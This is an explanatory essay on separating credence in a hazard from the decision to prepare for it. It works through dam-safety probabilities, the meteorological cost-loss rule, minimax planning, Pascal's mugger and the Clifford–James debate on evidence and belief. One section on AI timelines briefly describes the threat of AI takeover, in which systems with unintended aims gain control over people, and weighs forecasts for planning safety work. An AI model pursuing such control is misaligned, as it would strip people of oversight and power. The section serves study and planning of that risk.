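# Acting as if a hazard is real and believing that it is: prudent planning and accurate belief under uncertainty

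## Whether a hazard exists and what to do about it

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a weak dam, a new virus or a fault in a power grid. Anyone responsible for dealing with a possible hazard has to ask how likely it is to exist and which precautions are worth taking. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, deals mostly with the first question, and decision theory, the study of rational choice, deals mostly with the second. Engineers, health officials and military planners have to answer both. It can make sense to spend a good deal of money guarding against a danger that will probably never appear, and the people who spend it need not believe that the danger is real.

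### The dam

Suppose inspectors estimate that a dam has a 5% chance of failing this year if the reservoir behind it stays full. A failure would cost $100 million. Partly draining the reservoir would cost $2 million and prevent the loss. Should the owner drain it?

The expected cost of an option is its average cost over many similar cases, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. Leaving the reservoir full has an expected cost of $5 million (5% of $100 million), and draining it costs $2 million either way, so draining is the better choice. Decision theorists usually work with utility, a measure of how good or bad an outcome is for the person choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives their basic rule as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. Dollars stand in for utility in the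 dam example.

The reservoir should therefore be drained, but the probability of the hazard is still 5%, because the calculation added no information about the dam. If draining cost $8 million, the same calculation would favour leaving the reservoir full, even though the dam's condition would be unchanged.

Draining the reservoir makes the dam very unlikely to fail this year, but it does not change the probability that the dam would fail with the reservoir full. In this example, "the hazard is real" refers to the second probability, which the inspectors estimated.

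Real dams are much safer than this one. The US Bureau of Reclamation owns 360 dams and dikes whose failure could do serious harm, and its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) set a basic reference line of 1 in 10,000 for the yearly probability of failure. The case for action is stronger above that line, and 5% is 500 times higher. The Bureau's procedure also keeps the two questions separate. A team lists the ways a dam could fail, breaks each into a chain of events, and multiplies the probability of the first event by the probability of each later event given the ones before it. The team also estimates how many people would die, and here the Bureau prefers reasonable best estimates with suitably wide ranges to "conservative" (deliberately pessimistic) assumptions. Adding a pessimistic margin at that stage would move part of the decision into the estimate, where it is hard to spot.

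The team argues for or against action only after making its estimate. It may not justify action solely because a dam lies above the line, or inaction solely because it lies below. Its written reasoning must also cover the dam's design, condition and past performance, and can go against the number in either direction. Estimating and deciding are less separate while building work is under way on a dam. The Bureau then wants estimates mainly to show that one method of working is safer than another, and it says outright that finding the "true" probability is not the purpose. That seems reasonable for a temporary risk that the builders can control, but nobody should later quote such a figure as a measurement of the dam.

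### Credence, reasons and assumptions

A person's *credence* in a claim is how probable they think it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident has a credence of 0.8. The inspectors' credence that the full dam would fail this year is 0.05.

Credence is different from belief in the everyday yes-or-no sense. In *Reasons and Belief*, the philosopher Daniel Fogal describes full belief as a settled commitment that a person relies on and resists reconsidering. Partial belief comes in degrees and leaves the question open. An inspector can truthfully say that she does not believe a dam will fail and still order the reservoir drained, without contradiction. The word "believe" can also mean anything from a best guess to a firm conviction, as Fogal points out, which makes "Do you believe in this threat?"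 a poor question to ask a planner.

*Evidence* is whatever bears on whether a claim is true, and an *evidential reason* is a consideration that makes the claim more or less likely. Water seeping out at the foot of the dam is an evidential reason to think that it will fail, and a clean test of its foundations is an evidential reason to think that it will hold. An evidential reason need not make a claim likely. In Fogal's example, if rain follows dark clouds on the horizon only 20% of the time, the clouds are still a reason to believe that it will rain, but they support only about 20% confidence. Similarly, suppose the inspection raised the dam's chance of failing from 1 in 10,000 to 5%. That 500-fold increase means the inspectors found strong evidence that the dam will fail, even though it will probably hold.

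A *strategic reason* favours believing a claim, or acting as if it were true, because of what would follow and not because the claim is any likelier. The $100 million loss is a strategic reason to drain the reservoir. There can be strategic reasons for beliefs too: residents who were convinced that the dam was about to go would pack faster. The best-known example runs the other way, towards false comfort. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who suspected that his ship was unsound, knew that repairs would be expensive and slow, and talked himself into sincere confidence that she was seaworthy. She sank with everyone aboard. The price of the repairs was a strategic reason to think well of the ship, and it was no evidence at all about the hull. Clifford thought the owner just as guilty if the ship came in safely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's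 *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), because the fault lay in how he had come by his confidence. (Whether a benefit can ever be a proper reason for belief is a matter of real dispute among philosophers.)

*Acting as if* a claim were true means choosing what one would choose if it were true, however confident one is in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* gives an example from the philosopher Daniel Speak. Thomas, who was brought up to distrust the police, is stuck in a dangerous spot, and an officer below is offering to catch him. Thomas has good evidence that the officer is reliable but cannot shake off his distrust, and he jumps anyway. The entry's general point is that a person can rationally act on a claim without believing it if there is a lot to gain should it turn out true.

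A person acts as if a hazard is real in one choice at a time, and their other choices usually reveal how likely they think it is. An owner who was certain that a dam would fail would have no use for another inspection, but an owner who thought the chance was 5% might drain the reservoir and order a second inspection on the same day.

Organisations similarly use *planning assumptions*, which are claims they accept in order to prepare. Philosophers use "acceptance" to mean taking a claim as a premise for some purpose without necessarily believing it. A planning assumption often describes a bad case rather than the most likely one. British planners use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding the wildest extremes. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which covers threats from pandemic influenza to extreme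 cold, states that these scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". Analysts write the scenario first, then score its harm and its likelihood separately. They score its likelihood within five years on a scale whose lowest step is under 0.2% and whose highest is over 25%. The agency offers no guidance on managing the risks because, in its view, management needs other kinds of expertise and has to weigh ethical, economic and political considerations.

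People can easily confuse how severe a scenario is with how likely it is. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) introduces the official public list of the most serious risks to the country, which includes a pandemic caused by a germ that nobody has yet identified. Planners are to assume that half the population falls ill, but they put the likelihood of such a pandemic at between 5% and 25%. A newspaper that reported "government expects half the country to fall ill" would turn an assumption about severity into a forecast.

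### Two opposite mistakes

The first mistake is to infer that a hazard is real because preparing for it is wise. Someone might conclude, for example, that a dam was about to collapse because its owner drained it. But the owner would drain this dam even at a 5% chance of collapse, when it is 19 times as likely to stand as to fail.

The thought is partly right, which makes the mistake harder to catch. A resident who knew nothing about the inspection can infer from the order to drain that competent people probably found a problem serious enough to justify spending $2 million. The resident can then reasonably become more confident that the dam is unsafe, perhaps about as confident as the inspectors, but no more than that. The inspectors learn nothing about the dam by signing the order, because they already had their estimate.

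The two kinds of reason can appear together in a single order. In February 2020 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the safety of many American dams, told the owner of Anderson Dam in California to start lowering its reservoir that October until no more water could drain out. The reasons FERC's *Anderson Dam* gives under the heading "Why Now?" include new information that parts of the project were more vulnerable to an earthquake than engineers had understood, and the fact that a catastrophic failure could affect tens of thousands of people. Both bear on the decision, but only the earthquake information bears on whether the dam would break. The size of the population downstream is a strategic reason and has no effect on the dam's strength.

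FERC said that the dam could suffer serious damage and might fail if an earthquake came while the water was high, not that it was going to fail. According to Valley Water's *Anderson Dam Seismic Retrofit*, the owner now keeps the reservoir at about 3% of its capacity and plans to start rebuilding the dam in January 2027. Years of a nearly empty reservoir are better evidence of how long it takes to rebuild a dam than of whether this one will fail, though they might well persuade a neighbour that it is doomed.

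The opposite mistake is to infer that preparing is foolish because the hazard is unlikely. Imagine a hundred dams like the one in the example, each with a 5% chance of failing and each costing $2 million to drain. Draining them all would cost $200 million, and for about 95 of them the money would prevent nothing. Draining none would lead to about five failures and a loss of about $500 million. The owners would drain only those five if they could identify them in advance, but they can't tell from the inspection which dams will fail, so they have only the 5% estimate for each.

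British reservoir policy prepares for a dam collapse without requiring anyone to believe that one is coming. The Cabinet Office's *Reservoir/dam collapse*, an entry in an earlier edition of the risk register, records that no dam in the United Kingdom has failed catastrophically since 1925, but its planning scenario is a sudden collapse with no time to evacuate nearby homes. Since 2020 the law has also required owners of large raised reservoirs to keep an emergency flood plan on site. Similarly, the government's guide describes a total failure of the national grid as highly unlikely but urges operators of critical sites to make sure that they have working backup generators.

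Low probability sometimes makes a precaution foolish. The Bureau of Reclamation gives the example of rebuilding an entire spillway (the channel that carries surplus water past a dam) to cut the yearly chance of failure from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million, and rules it out because the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. So the objection that a hazard is unlikely can be valid, but it is incomplete without the cost of the precaution and the size of the loss. Those figures also determine how likely the hazard must be for the precaution to be worthwhile.

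Both mistakes come from ignoring the potential $100 million loss, which was large enough to justify draining even at a 5% chance. Someone who ignores the loss assumes that a firm decision must rest on a firm belief, or that a weak belief must lead to a weak decision.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Whether the two questions can be kept separate is a matter for argument. The dam example provides one such argument. When the cost of draining changes but the inspectors' findings stay the same, the right action changes and the right credence does not. Philosophers have harder cases in which the questions may not be separable, and working through those also takes argument. But argument can't establish that a frightened town council will keep its estimate of the risk at 5%.

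Psychologists can test whether the stakes affect people's probability estimates by describing the same uncertain event to two groups, making it harmless for one and disastrous for the other, and comparing the probabilities they report. Anyone can also check forecasters' recorded probabilities against what happened. This kind of evidence can show that people's estimates shift when the stakes rise, and by how much. It cannot show whether the shift is justified, and a volunteer judging an invented danger in a laboratory may not behave like an official facing a real one.

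Case histories also record what a government did when it treated a possible danger as an established one, who paid for it, and whether anyone later corrected the estimate. They are the most vivid evidence and the easiest to misread, because each case happened only once and no one can observe the result of a different decision. For example, an owner who drains a reservoir because the dam might fail never learns whether it would have held.

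## When it is rational to act on a hazard that is probably not there

### The cost-loss rule

Draining the dam's reservoir is not worthwhile if it costs more than $5 million, the expected cost of leaving it full. Meteorologists have a general rule for finding this threshold, because people who use weather forecasts face the same choice every day. For example, a road crew has to decide whether to grit roads that may not freeze.

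Let C be the cost of protecting, L the loss if the hazard strikes someone unprotected, and p the probability that it strikes. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens, while someone who doesn't pays pL on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than pL, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. The ratio C/L is the *action threshold*, the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost.

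For the dam, C is $2 million and L is $100 million, so the threshold is 2%. The inspectors' credence of 5% exceeds it, so the owner should drain.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this way of modelling the choice to the meteorologist Anders Ångström in 1922. Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972) credits Thompson and Brier (1955) with showing that the rule gives the lowest total expense over a long run of such decisions. Forecasters still use it to evaluate their forecasts. For example, *MW-Nowcast* (2026) scores a system for predicting extreme rain by how much money it would save users with different thresholds.

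Thresholds in real trades tend to be low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. At thresholds that low, many sound precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary, as with the hundred dams.

Because thresholds differ, a forecaster who announces only "rain" or "no rain" makes part of every user's decision for them. Carter points out that forecasting the more likely outcome assumes a threshold of 50%, and few growers or road crews have one that high. Richardson studied five-day-ahead forecasts of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. A single yes-or-no forecast gave no benefit to users with thresholds below 20% or above 60%. Probability forecasts helped all users more, since each could apply their own threshold.

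Precautions often prevent only part of a loss, so L should include only the part that the precaution would prevent. If draining the reservoir would prevent only $50 million of the $100 million loss, the threshold rises to 4%, and the owner should still drain it. If draining would prevent only $30 million, the threshold is nearly 7%, and the owner should not.

### What the average leaves out

The rule minimises average expense, a sensible aim for a road crew that makes the same decision all winter. It is less obviously sensible for the owner of one dam, who could go bankrupt before costs average out over many decisions.

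Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through an example of a month with a 1-in-30 chance of a damaging event, such as a hard freeze, on each of 30 days. An unprotected freeze costs 1 unit, and protecting for a day costs a tenth of a unit. Protecting lowers the average cost only when the chance of a freeze is above 10%. The daily chance is about 3%, so someone without a forecast should never protect. Never protecting costs 1 unit a month on average, against 3 units for protecting every day. But the monthly cost varies a great deal, since about a quarter of months would bring two or more freezes, and about one in sixty would bring four or more, which costs more than protecting every day.

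Stephenson then gave the user an imperfect warning system with adjustable sensitivity. The setting with the lowest average loss raised a false alarm on 8% of the harmless days. The setting that best limited the rare months with very large losses raised one on 23%. The difference grows as events become rarer, because a few huge losses then account for more of the risk. Two organisations could therefore agree about the weather and still use very different alarm settings if one could not survive a bad month.

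The dam's owner can allow for the risk of bankruptcy without changing the inspectors' probability estimate. In dollars, the loss is 50 times the cost of draining, which gives the 2% threshold. If losing $100 million would be 200 times as bad for this owner as spending $2 million, the threshold is 0.5%. Richardson calls such a user risk-averse and thinks most users probably are. The owner's fear of ruin belongs in the measure of the loss, where other people can see it and dispute it.

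### Deciding now or waiting

The rule so far assumes that the owner must decide today. Often a better forecast is on the way, and the owner can act now or act later with more information.

*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss rule to the choice between acting now and waiting for a better forecast. In its example, the organiser of an outdoor event on Saturday can cancel cheaply on Thursday or pay more to cancel on Friday, when the forecast will be better. Bad weather on the day costs most of all. On Thursday, the organiser needs to estimate the probability that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to justify cancelling, and the probability of bad weather if it isn't. The expected cost of waiting is the first probability times Friday's cancellation fee, plus the chance of going ahead times the second probability times the loss from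 bad weather. If Thursday's fee is lower than that, the organiser should cancel on Thursday.

The same calculation works for the dam. Suppose a second inspection is due, with a 10% chance of finding a serious defect. Finding one would raise the inspectors' credence to 41%, and finding none would lower it to 1%. (These must average to 5%, their current credence.) Suppose also that draining after the inspection would cost $3 million instead of $2 million. If the owner waits, there is a 10% chance of paying $3 million to drain and a 90% chance of leaving the reservoir full with a 1% chance of losing $100 million. Waiting therefore costs an average of $0.3 million plus $0.9 million, or $1.2 million, which is less than the $2 million it costs to drain now. The owner should wait, even though 5% is well above the threshold.

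Waiting is riskier when the hazard could strike in the meantime. The weather example leaves this risk out because the rain could not arrive before Saturday. If there were an extra 1% chance that the dam would fail before the second inspection, the expected cost of waiting would rise by about $1 million, and the owner should drain the reservoir at once. Jewson and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should cancel early unless doing so is cheaper holds for their organiser, but not for hazards that can strike during the wait.

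On simulated forecasts, the method did at least as well as simpler strategies and often better. On real temperature forecasts, it did better overall, although the best simpler strategy beat it in some settings.

Two hazards that seem equally likely can therefore call for different plans. If a hazard has a 5% chance of being real and an inspection next month will settle the question, waiting a month may be justified. Waiting is not justified if nobody will be able to improve the 5% estimate before the hazard arrives, since it would leave people exposed without giving them any new information. A coastal flood defence meant to last until 2100, one of the examples that Jewson and colleagues give, falls in between because building now protects the town sooner, while waiting gives engineers better estimates of how high the sea will be.

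### Putting effort where it makes the most difference

A planner may be fairly sure that a hazard is coming but unsure when, and have to choose which date to prepare for. Preparing for a less likely date can be the better choice if preparation would do far more good in that case. People who make this point often use *leverage* to mean the amount of good that one's effort would do in a given case.

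Suppose a hazard has a 0.2 probability of coming early and a 0.8 probability of coming late, and the planner can afford only one plan. The early plan gains 10 if the hazard comes early, the late plan gains 1 if it comes late, and each gains nothing otherwise. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the early plan and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the late plan. So the planner should prepare for an early hazard while still believing that a late one is four times as likely.

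Now suppose the late plan would gain 3, more than the planner thought. Its expected gain rises to 2.4, which beats 2, so the planner should switch to it. The probabilities stay at 0.2 and 0.8. Since a late hazard is four times as likely as an early one, planning for an early hazard is right only when it would gain more than four times as much as planning for a late one.

The gains in this sum measure the difference the plan makes, which can be very different from the size of the disaster. If nobody could do anything in time about a terrible early hazard, planning for it gains nothing, and it should get no weight in the plan however likely it is. Budgets can also be split, and the first million spent on an early hazard usually does more good than the tenth. The best plan is therefore often a mixture, with more money going to the case where it does the most good.

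### The dispute over AI timelines

People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence have argued about this for years. Their "timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach some very high level of ability, such as doing AI research without human help. Many worry about an AI takeover, in which systems with unintended aims gain control over people. They disagree about both the forecasts and which dates to plan for.

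The case for planning on early arrival is that if powerful AI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra person will count for more. The danger of a takeover will also be greater because there will have been less time to prepare. Someone who accepts both points could think early arrival fairly unlikely and still spend their whole career preparing for it.

*Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, from the research group Forethought, examines the argument by comparing scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It explicitly leaves aside how likely each one is. The researchers accept that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, but they list considerations on the other side, including that with more time, people working on safety can recruit, train and raise money, and will understand the problem better.

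They also ask how good the future would be without a takeover, because preventing a takeover is worth more if what follows is better. If AI arrives later, institutions have more time to deal with other threats, such as a small group using AI to seize power, but the chance that authoritarian governments will have more influence also rises. Two of the researchers roughly estimated how much more a future without takeover would be worth if AI research became fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. One said 29% and the other 54%. On those figures, someone should aim at 2027 only if they could cut the risk of takeover by at least 29% (or 54%) more in that scenario than in the 2035 one.

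Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start work immediately can probably plan for the short scenario. Donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years, so they should plan for something nearer 2035. People whose work aims to improve the world after a takeover has been avoided should plan for ten years or more. The researchers admit that a slightly different model, or doing the exercise on a different day, could easily have reversed their comparison of the short and longer scenarios. The estimated gains can therefore be as uncertain as the dates.

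In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that well-informed people disagree so much that nobody should be confident of a narrow range of years. His own median, written earlier in 2026, was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. This uncertainty does not entitle a government to pick whichever date it likes. Ord compares that to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also doesn't think governments can wait for a better forecast, because he expects the uncertainty to last until the events are already happening.

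Ord supports hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for the early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, and he thinks governments do too little of it. He worries that people who already work on AI safety may have gone further and bet on early arrival, neglecting projects that take years to have an effect. A book, for example, takes about five years. He put the chance of transformative AI within that time at about 1 in 5, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

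New evidence then changed the probabilities. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they now expected AI in 2027 so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. It estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance to so large an effect by that date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects revised forecasts from several prominent people but notes that there are many sceptics.

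In the worked example, this is like raising the probability of early arrival from 0.2 to 0.6. With a late gain of 3, planning for early arrival now has an expected gain of 6, compared with 1.2 for planning for late arrival. The planner goes back to the early plan, this time because of the evidence.

The two kinds of reason can be hard to separate in practice. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, advises most people in the field to focus on work that could slow or pause AI development within 6 to 12 months. Part of the case is a forecast that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may arrive around early 2028. The other part is Jurkovic's view that, if the leading company fails to make its systems safe, in many cases only a slowdown within those 6 to 12 months would avert a catastrophe. A reader who rejected the forecast might still accept some of the plan.

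Many people who hear "prepare for 2027" take it to mean "it will happen in 2027". Valentine (2025), *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggested that people should reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt much like 2025. One commenter replied that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought the 2030s most likely. They thought it reasonable to give early dates more attention, since those cases need action now, but expected many readers to conclude that people had confidently predicted them. Ord has a similar worry about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario whose authors meant it as an illustration but which many news outlets reported as a precise prediction.

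The complaint is a good one, but it is about how people describe a plan, and the plan itself may still be sound. Saying "we are preparing for 2027, which we think is 20% likely" would remove most of the confusion. Readers can also check whether a stated forecast is really a strategy, because someone who chose a date to make people hurry would have no reason to move it later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, moved his dates later after it came out. He then moved them earlier in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited new measurements of the length of coding tasks AI could complete.

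### Planning for the worst case

All of this requires probabilities, and some planners have none they trust. They may instead choose the option whose worst expected loss is smallest, a policy known as *minimax*.

Suppose a flood is coming down one of two valleys, and a county can divide its pumps between them. Without pumps, a flood would cost $30 million in the north valley and $10 million in the south. Sending a fraction of the pumps to a valley prevents that fraction of its loss. If the county sends all the pumps north, the worst case is a flood in the south, which costs $10 million. If it splits them equally, the worst case is a flood in the north, which costs $15 million. The minimax plan, which has the smallest worst-case loss, is to send three quarters of the pumps north. The loss is then $7.5 million whichever valley floods.

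In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax plan like this one also minimises expected loss for one particular set of probabilities. These are the *least favourable* probabilities, under which even the best possible plan has the highest expected loss. Here they are a 25% chance of a flood in the north and a 75% chance of one in the south. With those probabilities, every split of the pumps has an expected loss of $7.5 million, so the county's split is as good as any other. With any other probabilities, some other split would do better than the county's.

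The 25% probability of a flood in the north comes entirely from the possible losses, so it doesn't show that the county believes a flood there is 25% likely. If new houses raised the possible loss in the south to $30 million, the least favourable probabilities would become 50% each, although nobody had learned anything about the rivers. An observer would also have trouble guessing the original probabilities from the plan, since the county sent most of its pumps to the valley with the lower probability. For the dam, draining is the minimax choice and every probability of failure from 2% to 100% is equally unfavourable, so there isn't even a single "as if" belief to attribute to the owner.

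Minimax can be expensive for a planner who has information. If a reliable forecast gave the north valley a 60% chance of flooding, sending every pump north would have an expected loss of $4 million, while the minimax plan would still cost $7.5 million. Carter compared such strategies using five-hour forecasts of cloud ceiling (the height of the cloud base) for aircraft at Seattle. His milder version of minimax treated each forecast probability as a range, found the worst expected expense for each action within that range, and picked the action whose worst was lowest. Expenses came to 11.2% of the losses that protection could have prevented, against 10.3% for simply using the forecast probabilities. Preparing every time for weather one category worse than the forecast cost 13.2%. An operator with little capital might be willing to pay the extra 0.9 points to avoid a run of bad losses, but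 always preparing for the worse category looks like poor value.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The cost-loss rule has no minimum probability. If the loss is large enough, the threshold falls as close to zero as one likes, and the rule starts to give strange advice. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a vast reward tomorrow. Pascal is almost certain that he is lying. But the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet. He could do the same with a threat to kill a trillion people. (Pascal's wager, about believing in God, has a similar structure.)

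One reply is that losses have a limit, so C/L cannot approach zero. Stephenson makes this assumption in studying rare weather events. It works well for a dam, whose failure can't destroy more than there is downstream, but it helps much less with threats to everyone. If the loss were all 8 billion people now alive, valued at $10 million each, the threshold probability for a $2 million precaution would be 1 in 40 billion. Some philosophers go further and hold that value itself levels off, so that beyond some point more lives add almost nothing. This defeats the mugger's argument, but it also implies being nearly indifferent between saving a huge number of people and saving twice as many.

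Others would ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but any risk can be divided into smaller ones. If a dam could fail in 1,000 different ways, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance, a cut-off of 1 in 50,000 would exclude every one of them, even though the total risk is about 1%. Adding up the ways one dam can fail solves this problem, but then it is unclear where to stop adding, because the risks could also be added across dams. If each of the Bureau of Reclamation's 360 dams and dikes had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of failing this year, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 3.5%.

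A third reply is that bigger claims deserve less credence. This is partly right. A liar can promise a large reward as easily as a small one, so an enormous reward is itself some evidence that the mugger is lying. But credence would have to fall at least as fast as the stakes rise, and it is hard to see what guarantees that. The reasoning about liars also doesn't apply to natural hazards such as asteroids, whose size nobody chose. And a person who lowered their credence only because they disliked the resulting advice would be making the same mistake as Clifford's shipowner.

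The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown why it is hard to find a comfortable answer. Most people would exchange a certainty of saving a thousand lives for a 99% chance of saving vastly more. They would then accept a chance 1% smaller for another vast increase, and so on. After about 2,300 such exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is 1 in 10 billion. Anyone who finds this final gamble absurd has to refuse one of the exchanges, although each looked like an improvement, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. A few philosophers accept the gamble, but there is no agreed solution.

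For practical planning, the most useful reply is probably that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to use them. The decision about the $2 million precaution changes if the true probability is 1 in 400 billion instead of 1 in 4 billion, and nobody could tell these apart from inspections or a track record. When probabilities are this small, the precaution might also be as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it. The money will usually be better spent on a hazard like the dam, where a method supports the 5% estimate.

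None of this is a reason to dismiss a 1% risk, let alone a 20% one. Nor does it support the "one percent doctrine", which treated a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack as a certainty, because a 1% chance justifies spending at most about 1% of the loss that the precaution would prevent. The dam and the mugger differ mainly in the evidence. Water at the foot of a dam is more likely if the dam is weak, whereas the mugger would make the same promises whether or not he could keep them.

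## Can a benefit be a reason to believe?

The dam's owner can drain the reservoir without believing the dam will fail, but some benefits come from the belief itself. An athlete who expects to win, for example, may run faster. Philosophers disagree about whether such a benefit can be a reason to hold the belief or only a reason to want to hold it.

### Pascal's wager

The best-known attempt to argue from a benefit to a belief comes from the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. He asked what a person stands to gain or lose by believing in God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* gives one version of his argument as a table of payoffs, which in simplified form looks like this:

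| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | Infinite reward | Some finite result |
| Do not believe | Some finite result | Some finite result |

If p is the probability that God exists, the expected value of believing is p times infinity plus a finite amount, which is infinite for any p above zero. The expected value of not believing is finite. So believing is the better bet even for someone who thinks God is very unlikely to exist.

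The table has well-known faults. Anyone can draw the same table for a rival god, or for a god who rewards only sceptics. The philosopher Alan Hájek has also pointed out that resolving to believe only if a coin lands heads is worth as much as believing outright, because an even chance of an infinite reward also has infinite expected value.

Even without these faults, it would be unclear what conclusion to draw from the table. Pascal imagined a listener who follows the argument and protests, "I am so made that I cannot believe." Pascal advised him to copy the faithful by taking holy water and having masses said, and said that belief would come. The wager can therefore be read as an argument for believing or for living as a believer would. A person can simply decide to live as a believer, so the ordinary rules of decision apply to that choice. Whether the payoffs are also a reason to believe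 is much more controversial.

Whether a benefit supports believing in a hazard or only acting as if it is real depends on what produces the benefit. In Pascal's wager, God rewards belief, so acting like a believer helps only if it leads to belief. In the dam case, the benefit comes from lowering the water, so an owner who drained the reservoir while thinking the dam was sound would prevent as much harm as one who was terrified of it. A vaccine or a backup generator likewise protects people whether or not they believe in the threat. People who argue that a threat is too serious not to believe in have usually shown only that it is too serious not to prepare for.

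The encyclopedia also distinguishes benefits that arrive only if the belief is true from benefits that arrive either way. If residents pack faster because they are sure the dam is about to fail, they benefit only if it does. A charity that raises more money when its donors are frightened gets the money whether or not the danger is real, so it can't tell from its income that the fear is mistaken.

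### Clifford's rule and James's reply

Clifford drew a general rule from his story of the shipowner who talked himself into trusting an unsound ship. It is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone", he wrote, to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He also condemned people who protect a belief by avoiding books and company that might challenge it. One careless belief may do no harm, but Clifford feared that people who got used to believing without evidence would lose the habit of testing things. Society would then, he thought, sink back into savagery.

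As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this is itself an argument from consequences, so it is open to cases where believing without good evidence has better consequences. Suppose aliens will destroy humanity unless Clifford comes to believe something for which he has no good evidence, and they give him pills that produce the belief. Surely he would do no wrong by taking them. Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, defends a milder rule that people have a moral obligation to believe on evidence alone, but that some very specific cases can override this obligation.

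The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He agreed that belief should follow the evidence wherever there is enough of it, but he allowed people to go by their hopes when the evidence cannot settle the matter and the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is *live* if both answers are real possibilities for the person, *forced* if doing nothing amounts to choosing, and *momentous* if the stakes are high or the chance may not come again.

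James reasoned that a person can go wrong by believing something false or by missing something true. Clifford's rule guards against false beliefs but makes people miss some truths, and James did not think it irrational to risk error when a great good was at stake. His best examples are truths that people can reach only by trusting first. For instance, someone who demands proof of goodwill before being friendly will make few friends. The philosopher Allen Wood objects that any restriction on belief, including James's own, might cut people off from some truth. He is right, but James's complaint was specifically that Clifford's rule excludes in advance every truth that depends on someone believing it first.

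Hazards seldom meet James's conditions. The dam's owner faces a live and momentous choice about whether to drain the reservoir, and that choice is forced because doing nothing leaves it full. But the owner doesn't have to choose between believing that the dam will fail and believing that it will hold, because a credence of 5% is available and the inspection supports it. Degrees of belief nearly always allow a position in between. And if the evidence about some hazard were useless, James would permit belief on either side. Frightened people could believe in the danger, and people who would have to pay for precautions could believe that all was well.

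### The case for evidence alone

Philosophers now call Clifford's followers evidentialists and James's followers pragmatists. They argue less about whether it is morally wrong to believe without enough evidence than about what counts as a reason for belief. Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief, while pragmatists hold that benefits can be reasons too.

Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, starts from a feature of our thinking that many pragmatists accept and that philosophers call transparency. When we ask whether to believe something, that question immediately gives way to the question of whether it is true. For example, a person who wonders whether to believe that it is snowing looks out of the window. If the same person were offered a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat, they would see the appeal of believing it but come no closer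 to doing so.

Shah then adds the premise that any reason must be able to guide someone, so a consideration is a reason for a person only if it could move them when they think the matter over. Benefits cannot move anyone who is deliberating about what to believe, so Shah concludes that they are not reasons for belief.

A pragmatist can answer that transparency is only a limit of human psychology that stops people from responding to good reasons. Shah asks what would explain such a limit. A general wish to have true beliefs is not enough, because a deceived husband might prefer a comforting falsehood and still be able to look only at the evidence when he asks himself whether his wife is faithful. Shah's explanation is that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct only if it is true. Assumptions and fantasies have no such standard, so a planner can simply decide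 to assume that half the country will fall ill.

Even if a belief is faulty when it is false, it doesn't obviously follow that only truth counts as a reason to believe. False assertions are faulty too, yet people sometimes have excellent reasons to lie. Shah could reply that people can decide to lie but not to believe. But the argument would then depend again on what people are able to do, which is the part that pragmatists most often attack.

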